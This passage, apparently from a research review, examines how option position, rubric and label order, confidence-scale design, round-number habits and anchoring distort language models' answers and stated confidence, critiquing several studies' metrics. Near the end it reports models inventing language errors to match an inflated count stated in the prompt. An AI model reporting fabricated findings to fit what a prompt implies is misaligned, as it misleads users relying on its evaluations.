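Making all the options identical measures the prior more directly, because any preference must then come from the letters or slots, not the content. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) ran this test on Laya, a small model that scores all the options at once instead of generating text. It assigned letters to slots at random, so the preference for letters could be measured separately from the preference for slots.

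With 12 identical options, the model gave an option between 4% and 18% of the probability depending on its position in the list. An equal split would give each option 8.3%. With three options, the most probable position received only 1.3 times as much as the least probable. The model also gave some letters more probability than others, though with 12 options letters had a smaller effect than position.

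The test can detect a position preference that doesn't show up on ordinary questions. At first, Laya changed its answer to 25.8% of ordinary questions when Khan and L reordered the options. Further training on questions with shuffled options lowered this to 7.2%. But with 12 identical options, the retrained model still gave the most likely slot 2.2 times as much probability as the least likely. It had mostly learned to give content more weight than position, and position still affected the probabilities when content didn't distinguish the options. Jeong and colleagues (2025) also measure position preferences without content, using many empty prompts.

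*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) used a related test with real answers to legal questions. It hid the question, showed only the options, and put the correct one in each slot in turn. A model that ignores content and picks the four slots 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time will have those same accuracies when the correct option is in each slot, and they add up to 100%. A sum above 100% means the model recognised something in the text. The model with the strongest slot preference was not the one that recognised the most, so a strong position bias doesn't imply a model is ignoring content.

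### How strong the effect is in larger models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The models answered about 14,000 questions four times each, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, then C, then D. A model unaffected by position would have the same accuracy each time. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies, in percentage points, for six of the models. The Chinese and Arabic tests used 1,425 questions each.

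| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step by step, Chinese | Step by step, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

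Li and colleagues conclude that larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce the bias. The evidence for reasoning is fairly good in English, where asking for it narrowed the gap in most models. The evidence for size is weaker. The smallest model was clearly the most biased in English, but Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when answering directly, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of over 20 points in Chinese. Li and colleagues also describe models trained to reason at length as almost immune, but that claim is based on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with. The options were always lettered A to D in order, so the gaps combine preferences for letters with preferences for positions.

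A gap in accuracy also doesn't capture changes that cancel out, as when moving the options turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two quantities. The *flip rate* is the share of questions where the model's choice changes when the options rotate through the slots. The *positional skew* is how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the slots. Multiplying the two gives the usual overall measure of bias, so a model that often changes its answer but leans slightly towards A can get the same score as one that rarely changes its answer but leans strongly.

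Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Answers changed mostly on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. The PriDe formula predicts this, because a prior can only reverse a close choice.

### Evidence that the effect is small

Some recent tests found very little position bias. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven commercial models whether actions in short moral stories were wrong or acceptable. Listing a verdict first made models only 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose it, and swapping the letters assigned to the verdicts had no effect.

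Huang and Zhang also varied the order of the options in a follow-up question that asked for the verdict again. This is a different measure from the 2.1 points, and most of the clear effects came from one model, gpt-5-mini. It favoured the verdict listed first by 15.8 points when it answered freely, but the one listed last by 12.9 points when it chose between letters and by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. So even a single model may have no fixed direction of bias.

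*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options in an American law school admission test. Frontier models such as GPT-5 changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers, and small models changed 25% to 30%. About as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Position bias could produce the same balance, because a random shuffle moves the correct answer into a favoured position about as often as out of one, but the paper takes the balance as a sign of randomness instead. The models' answers were also spread evenly over the letters, which is better evidence against position bias.

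High accuracy also limits how much bias a test can reveal. If a model changes its choice when the options are reordered, at least one of its answers must be wrong. Ok and colleagues show that the flip rate therefore can't exceed the number of options times the error rate. A model that is right 98% of the time on five-option questions can have a flip rate of at most 10%, however strong its prior. Tamba (2026) raises the same concern in the title *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, and tested models from four companies on five MMLU subjects, using every possible order of the options.

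Something similar may have happened with the moral stories, although they have no answer key. In 82.7% of story-model pairs, the model gave the same verdict all 33 times, whichever was listed first. If the order effect came entirely from the other 17.3%, it would average about 12 points in those pairs.

List order can have a large effect on answers to questions without a right answer, even in recent models. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) had models choose which of two of their own attributes a future update should improve. The order had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B, but it changed the choices of Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B on nearly half of the pairs with a clear winner. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that models favoured first-listed candidates as much as they favoured any demographic group. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026),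 which used multiple-choice questions about videos, only weak models favoured early options, but models at every ability level avoided the last one.

List position rarely changes a strong model's answer to a question it can answer reliably. It still changes some strong models' answers when they have little basis for choosing one option, which is also when a confidence report would be most useful. Laya, for example, changed its answer on 54% of the questions in the third where its probabilities were lowest, compared with 8% in the third where they were highest.

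These studies don't show that *stated* confidence changes with the order of the options. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, Huang and Zhang measured verdicts, and Khan and L used the probabilities that Laya assigned to options. A model generates its stated confidence in separate tokens, usually after the answer, so a preference for a position could raise the probability of "A" without affecting the number that follows. If reordering changes the answer itself, the two confidence numbers refer to different answers, so the difference between them isn't a format effect. A fair test has to compare stated confidence across orders in which the model gives the same answer.

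### The order of rating labels

The closest evidence on confidence labels comes from models that grade text using a *rubric*, a list of scores with a description of each. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade chatbot answers, stories and summaries from 1 to 5. They gave each model the rubric in ten orders, such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. Each score kept its description and appeared twice in each position, so a model unaffected by order would choose the score in each position 20% of the time.

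The preferences differed between models. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last slot 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first slot more often than the last, 27.8% to 16.8%, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Each score kept its description when the order changed, so these are preferences for slots rather than particular scores. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference, and more reasoning didn't reliably help the two GPT-OSS models.

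Xu and colleagues also found that, for the models that benefited from averaging across orders, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human graders that ten orders gave, and five gave about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Repeating a single order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement, so the benefit came mostly from changing the order, not from asking more often.

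These effects can change which text wins. With four candidate texts, averaging scores over ten orders gave a different winner from the standard order in 15% to 41% of cases. Slot preference may not explain all of these changes, since the winner changed in 21% to 38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, which is nearly unbiased. Some changes may come from ties, because a single order gives whole-number scores that can easily tie, and averaging breaks the ties.

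A list of confidence labels running from "certain" down to "guessing" is much like a rubric. If the models' position preferences in rubrics also applied here, Gemma-3-27B would report lower confidence with this list than with its reverse, and GPT-OSS-20B would report higher. This is a prediction, because Xu and colleagues asked for quality scores, not confidence. Since the preferences differ in direction, no single correction would suit every model.

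Label order might do more than raise or lower confidence overall. Suppose the only labels are "sure" and "unsure", and the model has a prior of 0.7 for the first slot and 0.3 for the second. The prior shifts the log-odds of "sure" by the same amount for every question, so the questions keep the same ranking by probability. But the user sees only the label. If the probability of "sure" based on content alone is between 0.3 and 0.7, the question gets "sure" when that label comes first and "unsure" when it comes second. Label order therefore determines which questions get the same confidence, which can change AUROC.

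Reversing the answer scale can have a large effect on a small model's answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3-mini to answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, as a member of each of ten groups. They reversed the scale for half of the samples, then converted the answers back to a common range from 0 to 1. For people over 30, the average was 0.47 with the original scale and 0.27 with the reversed one. The difference was between 0.17 and 0.23 for all ten groups. For versions of the model trained on posts from each group, it was between 0.13 and 0.30.

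In both cases the model favoured later options. A difference of 0.20 on this range equals 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, though if the two orders distort the answers equally, each is off by only 10. Williams and colleagues don't say whether the numbers moved with the labels, so the model may have favoured later slots, higher numbers or both. Their results also concern attitudes, where a model has no fact to recall, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for confidence in a factual answer.

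### Place in a batch

When users save time by asking for several ratings in one prompt, the order of the criteria can change the scores. Xu and colleagues had models grade a text on four or six criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance, and varied the order. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. On average, a criterion's score differed by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale between its best and worst positions, depending on the model and the type of text. The largest difference was 0.8 points.

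If stated confidence behaved similarly, asking for it in a batch could change how the questions rank, because each question's position would affect its score. But separate factual questions are less closely related than several criteria applied to one text, so a model might carry less over from one question to the next. The cause of any effect would also be uncertain, because a model writes each score after the earlier ones. A low fifth score might be due to its position or to the four scores before it.

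## Round numbers and the choice of scale

Models use only a few of the 101 numbers on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. In *Rescaling Confidence*, Dai (2026) tested how much stated confidence depends on which numbers the scale includes. Six models answered the same questions using confidence scales that differed in how fine they were, where they started and whether they ended on round numbers.

The experiment used 1,000 questions from the MMLU exam, 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems and 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number. The lowest number always meant "no confidence at all" and the highest "absolute certainty".

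### How few numbers models use

The table gives Dai's results for the usual 0 to 100 scale, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Most common reply | Its share of replies | Share of the top three replies | Different values used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 0.82 |
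| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 0.74 |

The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and three values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's replies. *Entropy*, a measure of how evenly replies are spread, was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, about what a model would have if it used two to four values equally often. Using all 101 values equally often would give 6.66 bits.

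Nearly all the replies were multiples of five, as Xiong and colleagues had found in older models. The round numbers are different on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two models rated their confidence in their own translations on this scale and used only multiples of 0.1.

This clustering makes ECE unreliable, because shifting a bin's edge can move a large share of the answers into a different bin. Dai calculated GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU as 0.082 with equal-width bins, but 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

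### Round numbers on irregular scales

Dai tried scales with irregular ends, such as 3 to 38, to test whether models favour multiples of five only because 0 and 100 are multiples of five. The observed share of multiples of five was 58% to 68%, compared with the 19% (7 of 36) expected if a model chose every whole number from 3 to 38 equally often.

| Scale | Multiples of five on the scale | Share if all numbers were equally likely | Observed share in the six models |
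|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 21 of 101 | 21% | 89% to 97% |
| 0 to 73 | 15 of 74 | 20% | 71% to 83% |
| 14 to 86 | 15 of 73 | 21% | 69% to 80% |
| 7 to 79 | 14 of 73 | 19% | 70% to 81% |
| 3 to 38 | 7 of 36 | 19% | 58% to 68% |

Models tend to reply near the top of a scale, but that can't explain the difference. For example, only 2 of the 9 whole numbers from 30 to 38 are multiples of five.

The models adapted somewhat, since the share of round numbers fell on every irregular scale. But on the 3 to 38 scale, 8.6% of GPT-5.2's replies and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's were clearly outside the range (1 or less, or 40 or more), compared with almost none on the 0 to 100 scale.

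### Why rounding isn't ignorance

A model that uses only three round numbers can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it answers 100 questions with these results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 48 |
| 95 | 30 | 24 |
| 80 | 20 | 8 |

The stated confidence numbers have an AUROC of 0.825 because right answers mostly have higher numbers than wrong ones. Rounding removes only the distinctions between answers given the same number, so a user can't tell which two of the answers marked 100 are wrong.

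Dai reports AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88, which suggest that the few confidence numbers the models used were quite informative, but two of these AUROCs conflict with other figures in the paper. On MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 66.1% of its answers. It was right on 83% of those, compared with 82% of all its answers. Because so many answers were tied at the top and were hardly more accurate than average, its AUROC could not exceed about 0.58, even if its lower numbers ranked the other answers perfectly. The same calculation gives limits of 0.63 and 0.64 for the other two sets of questions, so Gemini's reported average of 0.79 is impossible unless some of the other figures are wrong. Qwen3-30B's reported 0.74 is also above its limit of about 0.69. The other four models can't be checked this way because their most common reply wasn't 100.

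These figures are weaker evidence than they look, though Xiong and colleagues also found that GPT-4's mostly round numbers had some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The small models in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* may be an exception, since their stated confidence was close to useless for this.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

To compare scales, Dai mainly used a measure from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how well people tell two things apart. Suppose a model has to decide whether sentences come from speech or writing. It replies "written" for 84% of the written sentences (its hit rate) and for 16% of the spoken ones (its false-alarm rate). Its sensitivity, called *d′* ("d-prime"), is:

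d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It is about 1 for 84% and −1 for 16%, so d′ is about 2. A model that guessed would have a d′ of 0.

Suppose the model also rates its confidence in each decision. *Meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind its decisions, would need to produce those ratings. The *M-ratio* is meta-d′ divided by d′. An M-ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence reflects all the evidence it used to decide. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means that the model's confidence reflects only part of that evidence.

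Dividing by d′ matters because confidence can't be informative about pure guesses. As Fleming and Lau explain in *How to measure metacognition* (2014), someone who guesses on a two-choice task gets half the answers right by luck and can't tell which half. Their confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5 because they lack knowledge of the task, not because they judge their own answers poorly.

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied the method to three two-choice tasks, the kind it was designed for. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. Their M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC mostly followed how easy the task was for the model, and its rank correlation with d′ was 0.9. In one comparison, a different model had the better confidence by AUROC than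 by M-ratio. Mistral essentially used only two of the five ratings on some tasks, yet all the M-ratios were above 0.5. This is better evidence that a model's ratings can be informative even when it uses few values.

### Does a scale from 0 to 20 work better?

Dai tested five scales that start at 0, adding an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to the original six. The average column covers all seven models.

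| Scale | Average M-ratio | 95% interval | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.70 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.82 | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.76 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

All seven models had a higher M-ratio on the 0 to 20 scale than on the 0 to 100 scale, by 0.03 to 0.08. The six main models also had a lower ECE on the 0 to 20 scale, with GPT-5.2 falling from 0.08 to 0.05. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the improvement didn't come simply from better answers. Dai recommends 0 to 20 as an alternative to the usual scale.

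GPT-5.2 spread its replies more widely on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. On MMLU, their entropy rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, equivalent to going from about three equally common values to about seven. It isn't obvious why the 0–20 scale should help, because a model that uses only multiples of five between 0 and 100 already has the same number of values to choose from, 21. If it converted 95 to 19 and 90 to 18, its confidence would carry the same information as before. Perhaps the model defaults to "19" less often than to "95".

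Raising the bottom of the 0–100 scale to 20 changed little, but raising it to 60 had the opposite effect, lowering the M-ratio in all six models, including from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.78 to 0.55 for Qwen3-235B. The models did not spread their replies across the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies spanned 7.8 points on the original scale but only about 1.2 on the new one, even though 60 now meant no confidence.

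### Problems with the comparison

Dai converted every scale to a range from 0 to 1, then counted each reply as "high" or "low" confidence before calculating meta-d′. The cut-off was either 0.9 or 0.95. These cut-offs let in different replies on different scales:

| Scale | High with a cut-off of 0.9 | High with a cut-off of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 to 20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
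| 0 to 50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0 to 100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |
| 0 to 97 | 88 to 97 | 93 to 97 |
| 60 to 100 | 97 to 100 | 99 and 100 |

On the 0 to 10 scale, a 9 counts as low confidence, just like a 1. That could lower the scores of the coarse scales even if the models used them well.

The cut-offs could also explain one of Dai's more surprising results. When the top of the scale moved from 100 to 97, the M-ratio fell by 0.02 in all six models, which Dai took as a sign that 100 attracts replies especially strongly. But with a cut-off of 0.95, a reply of 95 counts as low on the 0 to 100 scale and high on the 0 to 97 scale, so the M-ratio could change even if the model gave the same replies. On the 60 to 100 scale, a reply of 95 counts as low with either cut-off, which may explain some of the fall there.

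The comparison between the 0–20 and 0–100 scales is less affected, since 95 and 19 always fall on the same side of the cut-off, as do 100 and 20. Only replies between the multiples of five, such as 97, can cause a mismatch. Still, Dai reports one M-ratio per scale without stating the cut-off. AUROC needs no cut-off and would be a fairer test, but Dai reports it only for the 0–100 scale.

A more basic problem is how Dai defines d′. None of the three question sets is a two-choice task like sorting spoken from written sentences. MMLU has four options, and the arithmetic problems have open answers. Dai describes d′ as the model's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, and meta-d′ as how well its confidence separates the two. But a model that gives one answer and one number can distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones only through the number. Both definitions therefore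 depend on confidence, and the M-ratio no longer compares confidence with a separate measure of ability.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, warns against using the M-ratio for open questions. If a researcher treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two choices, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of results, and their ratio stays near 1 however good the confidence is. Cacioli had used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper, and replacing it reversed the conclusion about which models had the more informative confidence. The replacement measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct disappears once the confidence is known:

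information about correctness in the confidence ÷ total uncertainty about correctness

This measure works for any kind of question. In Cacioli's tests, which used token probabilities instead of stated confidence, it ranked four models in the same order as AUROC. Servajean and Servajean are less strict about the M-ratio. They say researchers can apply it to open questions, though some of its assumptions may then fail.

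Dai's M-ratios go as low as 0.40, so Dai can't have used exactly the calculation Cacioli describes. But the underlying d′ values look odd, because dividing each model's meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives a d′ of 1.9 to 2.0 for all six models on the 0 to 100 scale, though their reported accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. On a two-choice task with no preference for either option, those accuracies would give d′ values of about 0.9 and 1.8.

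The implied d′ also changes with the confidence scale, which it shouldn't if it measures ability at the task. For Llama 4 Scout, it falls from 2.00 on the 0 to 100 scale to 1.87 on the 0 to 20 scale. Scout's meta-d′ rose by only 2%, while its M-ratio rose by 9%, so most of the apparent improvement in M-ratio came from the smaller d′.

Dai repeated the comparison between the 0–20 and 0–100 scales with more randomness in token selection and with different wording. To two decimal places, the gain was 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for Llama 4 Maverick every time, which is surprisingly little variation for partly random replies. These checks used the same measure as the original comparison, so they can't rule out the problems above.

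A 0 to 20 scale is therefore easy to try, but its benefit is not well established. Meta-d′ also improved, by 0.08 for GPT-5.2 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.14), so there may well be a small real benefit. A developer could check by comparing AUROC on both scales, using questions with known answers.

### Other tests of scale design

No one seems to have independently replicated the 0 to 20 result for stated confidence. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) tested 17 ways of asking for confidence, including percentages, decimals and five-level scales, but not a 0 to 20 scale. It found that reliability depended strongly on how the question was asked. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) compared only the 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 scales.

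*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models' grades agreed best with people's on a scale from 0 to 5, which was the worst of Dai's five scales. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since agreeing with a person about the quality of a text is a different task from recognising one's own mistakes. But they make it less likely that one scale is best for every purpose.

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales, including 0 to 10 and 0 to 20. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the range on average, and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the range. Some of this movement is unavoidable, because a scale with three whole numbers can't represent a score a quarter of the way up. Giving the models detailed scoring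 criteria did not make them more consistent.

Toxicity scores were the most sensitive, particularly to whether the scale included negative numbers. Jo and colleagues point out that toxicity runs from none to a lot, while sentiment and political leaning run between two opposites. Confidence usually runs from none to certain, so negative numbers may affect it in the same way, just as they affected the German survey respondents' ratings of their own success.

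### Where the habit might come from

Dai also examined token probabilities in Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B at the point where the models write their confidence. On the 0 to 100 scale, multiples of five had 92.4% of the probability among the leading tokens in Llama and 94.1% in Qwen, so the preference for round numbers was already strong before the model selected a token. On the 0 to 20 scale, the figures were 67.3% and 69.8%.

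Dai suggests that models favour round numbers because these numbers are common in training text. Xiong and colleagues also noted that models' confidence numbers resemble how people express confidence in such text. If this is right, multiples of five should have high token probabilities, and they do.

But the models' use of round numbers could have other explanations. Developers may have trained the models on examples of good replies that contained round numbers. Or a model may have only a rough signal of its own certainty, and have learned that people state rough estimates in round numbers. In that case, a round number would fairly reflect how imprecise the signal is.

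Dai reports a correlation above 0.9 in both models between the token probability of round numbers and how often the models printed them. This can't show whether models favour round numbers because they are common in training text, since a model set to print its most probable token will print round numbers when they have most of the probability. A better test would count how often each number appears in the training text and check whether models favour the common ones, or train models on text in which other numbers are common.

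The lower figures on the 0 to 20 scale are also hard to interpret. On that scale, 95% becomes 19, which is not a multiple of five. A model that still answered in steps of 5% would therefore seem to favor round numbers less, even though its behavior had not changed.

### Reversing the scale

Reversing which end of the scale means "good" is another way to separate the meaning of a number from a habit of writing it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, did this with seven models that grade text, so their results concern model judges, not stated confidence. On a five-point scale, "excellent" was 5 in the normal version and 1 in the reversed version. They converted the reversed scores back, so each text's two scores would match if the model followed the descriptions.

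A model can also change its score when the prompt stays the same, even if it always chooses the most probable token. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal version twice as a baseline. The table shows how often each of six of the judges gave the same summary the same score.

| Judge | Same scale twice | Normal and reversed scale | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
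| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma four times as much as GPT-5.4, compared with how often each model repeated its score when nothing changed. Gemma almost always repeated its score in that baseline and GPT-5.4 did so less often, but each model kept the same score about 81% of the time when the scale was reversed. Across five benchmarks, reversing the scale reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two percentage points in 30 of them.

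These percentages don't distinguish a shift in the overall level of scores from a change in ranking. But on one benchmark, Kim and colleagues also ranked the systems that had written the texts by their average score. Five of the seven judges produced the same ranking in both scale directions. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.286, so its ranking depended largely on the direction of the scale.

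Dai's study includes a small test in which GPT-5.2 answered MMLU questions with the confidence scale reversed, so that the lowest number meant certain and the highest meant no confidence. The M-ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.91 on the 0 to 100 scale and from 0.97 to 0.94 on the 0 to 20 scale. GPT-5.2 seems to have followed the reversed scale on most questions, because if it had kept giving high numbers to its surest answers, those answers would have counted as its least confident. The result doesn't show whether its overall confidence rose or fell, because the M-ratio is designed not to reflect such shifts.

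### Letters and Roman numerals

If numbers are the problem, other labels could replace them. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* with five model judges, so the evidence is again about grading. They replaced the scores 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v and kept the descriptions the same. The table shows the results for 2,780 texts that people had also graded. Its last three columns give the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores.

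| Judge | Scores changed by letters | Scores changed by Roman numerals | Correlation, 1 to 5 | Correlation, letters | Correlation, Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 17% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 20% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 29% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 25% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 33% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

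The new labels changed between a sixth and a third of the scores but had little effect on agreement with people. There was no repeat run with the original labels, so some of the changes may be noise. For comparison, GPT-4o mini changed about 6% of its scores on the same benchmark when Kim and colleagues ran it twice with the same scale.

The judges also kept most of their preferences for particular grades. GPT-4o, for example, favoured a score of 4, and its distribution of grades was much the same with the new labels, so the preference can't come only from the character "4". If confidence works the same way, replacing numbers with letters would remove multiples of five, but models could still favour the upper end of the scale.

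## Numbers already present in the prompt

A request for confidence often contains numbers besides the ends of the scale. The numeric prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* defines 70 as moderately confident. Other prompts show the reply format with a sample such as "Confidence: 85", or give worked examples with a confidence number for each answer. If a model copies these numbers or shifts its estimate towards them, its stated confidence partly reflects the numbers the prompt writer chose.

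Psychologists call the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate *anchoring*. Most experiments on anchoring in language models test factual estimates, such as the weight of a pelican, and only a few test confidence.

### The original experiment and its two forms

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

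Later researchers separated experiments in which people first answer a comparison question from those in which they merely see an irrelevant number before making their estimate. A comparison question can carry information about the answer, while a number from a slot machine doesn't. For example, someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords seems to consider 2,500 plausible, so moving an estimate towards it isn't entirely unreasonable.

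Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, built both forms for models. They had a model draft questions, and people then checked them and tried to keep only those whose answers models didn't already know. For the 60 comparison questions, the tested model first replied "Higher" or "Lower" and then gave a number in the same conversation. They ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and measured the pull with an index from research on people:

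anchoring index = |median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference to the answers, and 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. The 1974 medians give (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 0.36. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference between the answers was statistically significant.

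For the other 40 questions, they put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before the question and compared the answers with those given without it. They counted one of these questions as anchored if the answers differed significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table shows six of the 11 models.

| Model | Average index, comparison first | Questions anchored, comparison first | Questions anchored, number only mentioned |
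|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because shifts in either direction can meet the 20% criterion, and so can random variation. A model that answered 5 kg or 10 kg at random would easily meet it without any influence from the slot machine. The significance test removes purely random differences, but a shift *away* from 114 would still count.

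Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning offers some protection, since the two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates. But these models also differ from the others in size and training. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning and found that more reasoning did not reduce anchoring. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it slightly on all five test questions, but five questions are too few to establish the effect.

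### Newer models

Irrelevant numbers seem to have much less influence on some recent models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 50 factual questions with anchors that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The prompt attributed the anchor to a random-number generator and asked for a comparison with it before the estimate. On a logarithmic version of the anchoring index, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, which means it followed the anchor almost completely. The much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low.

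In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of a Gemini model answered too many of the questions correctly, which left little room for a random number to shift their answers, so Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for them. Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed this screening, and neither model's answers shifted significantly toward the random numbers.

Recent models can still follow a number closely when the prompt presents it as fact. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. One prompt overstated the true number of errors by two, and another understated it by two.

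| Model | Change in number of errors reported |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 |

GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average when the prompt gave no count, but when the prompt gave an inflated count, it reported exactly that number for every passage. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one, then added five unsupported corrections to reach the prompt's count of six. The Gemini models hardly changed their counts, but they also missed many errors under every prompt, so their stability isn't a sign of better judgment.

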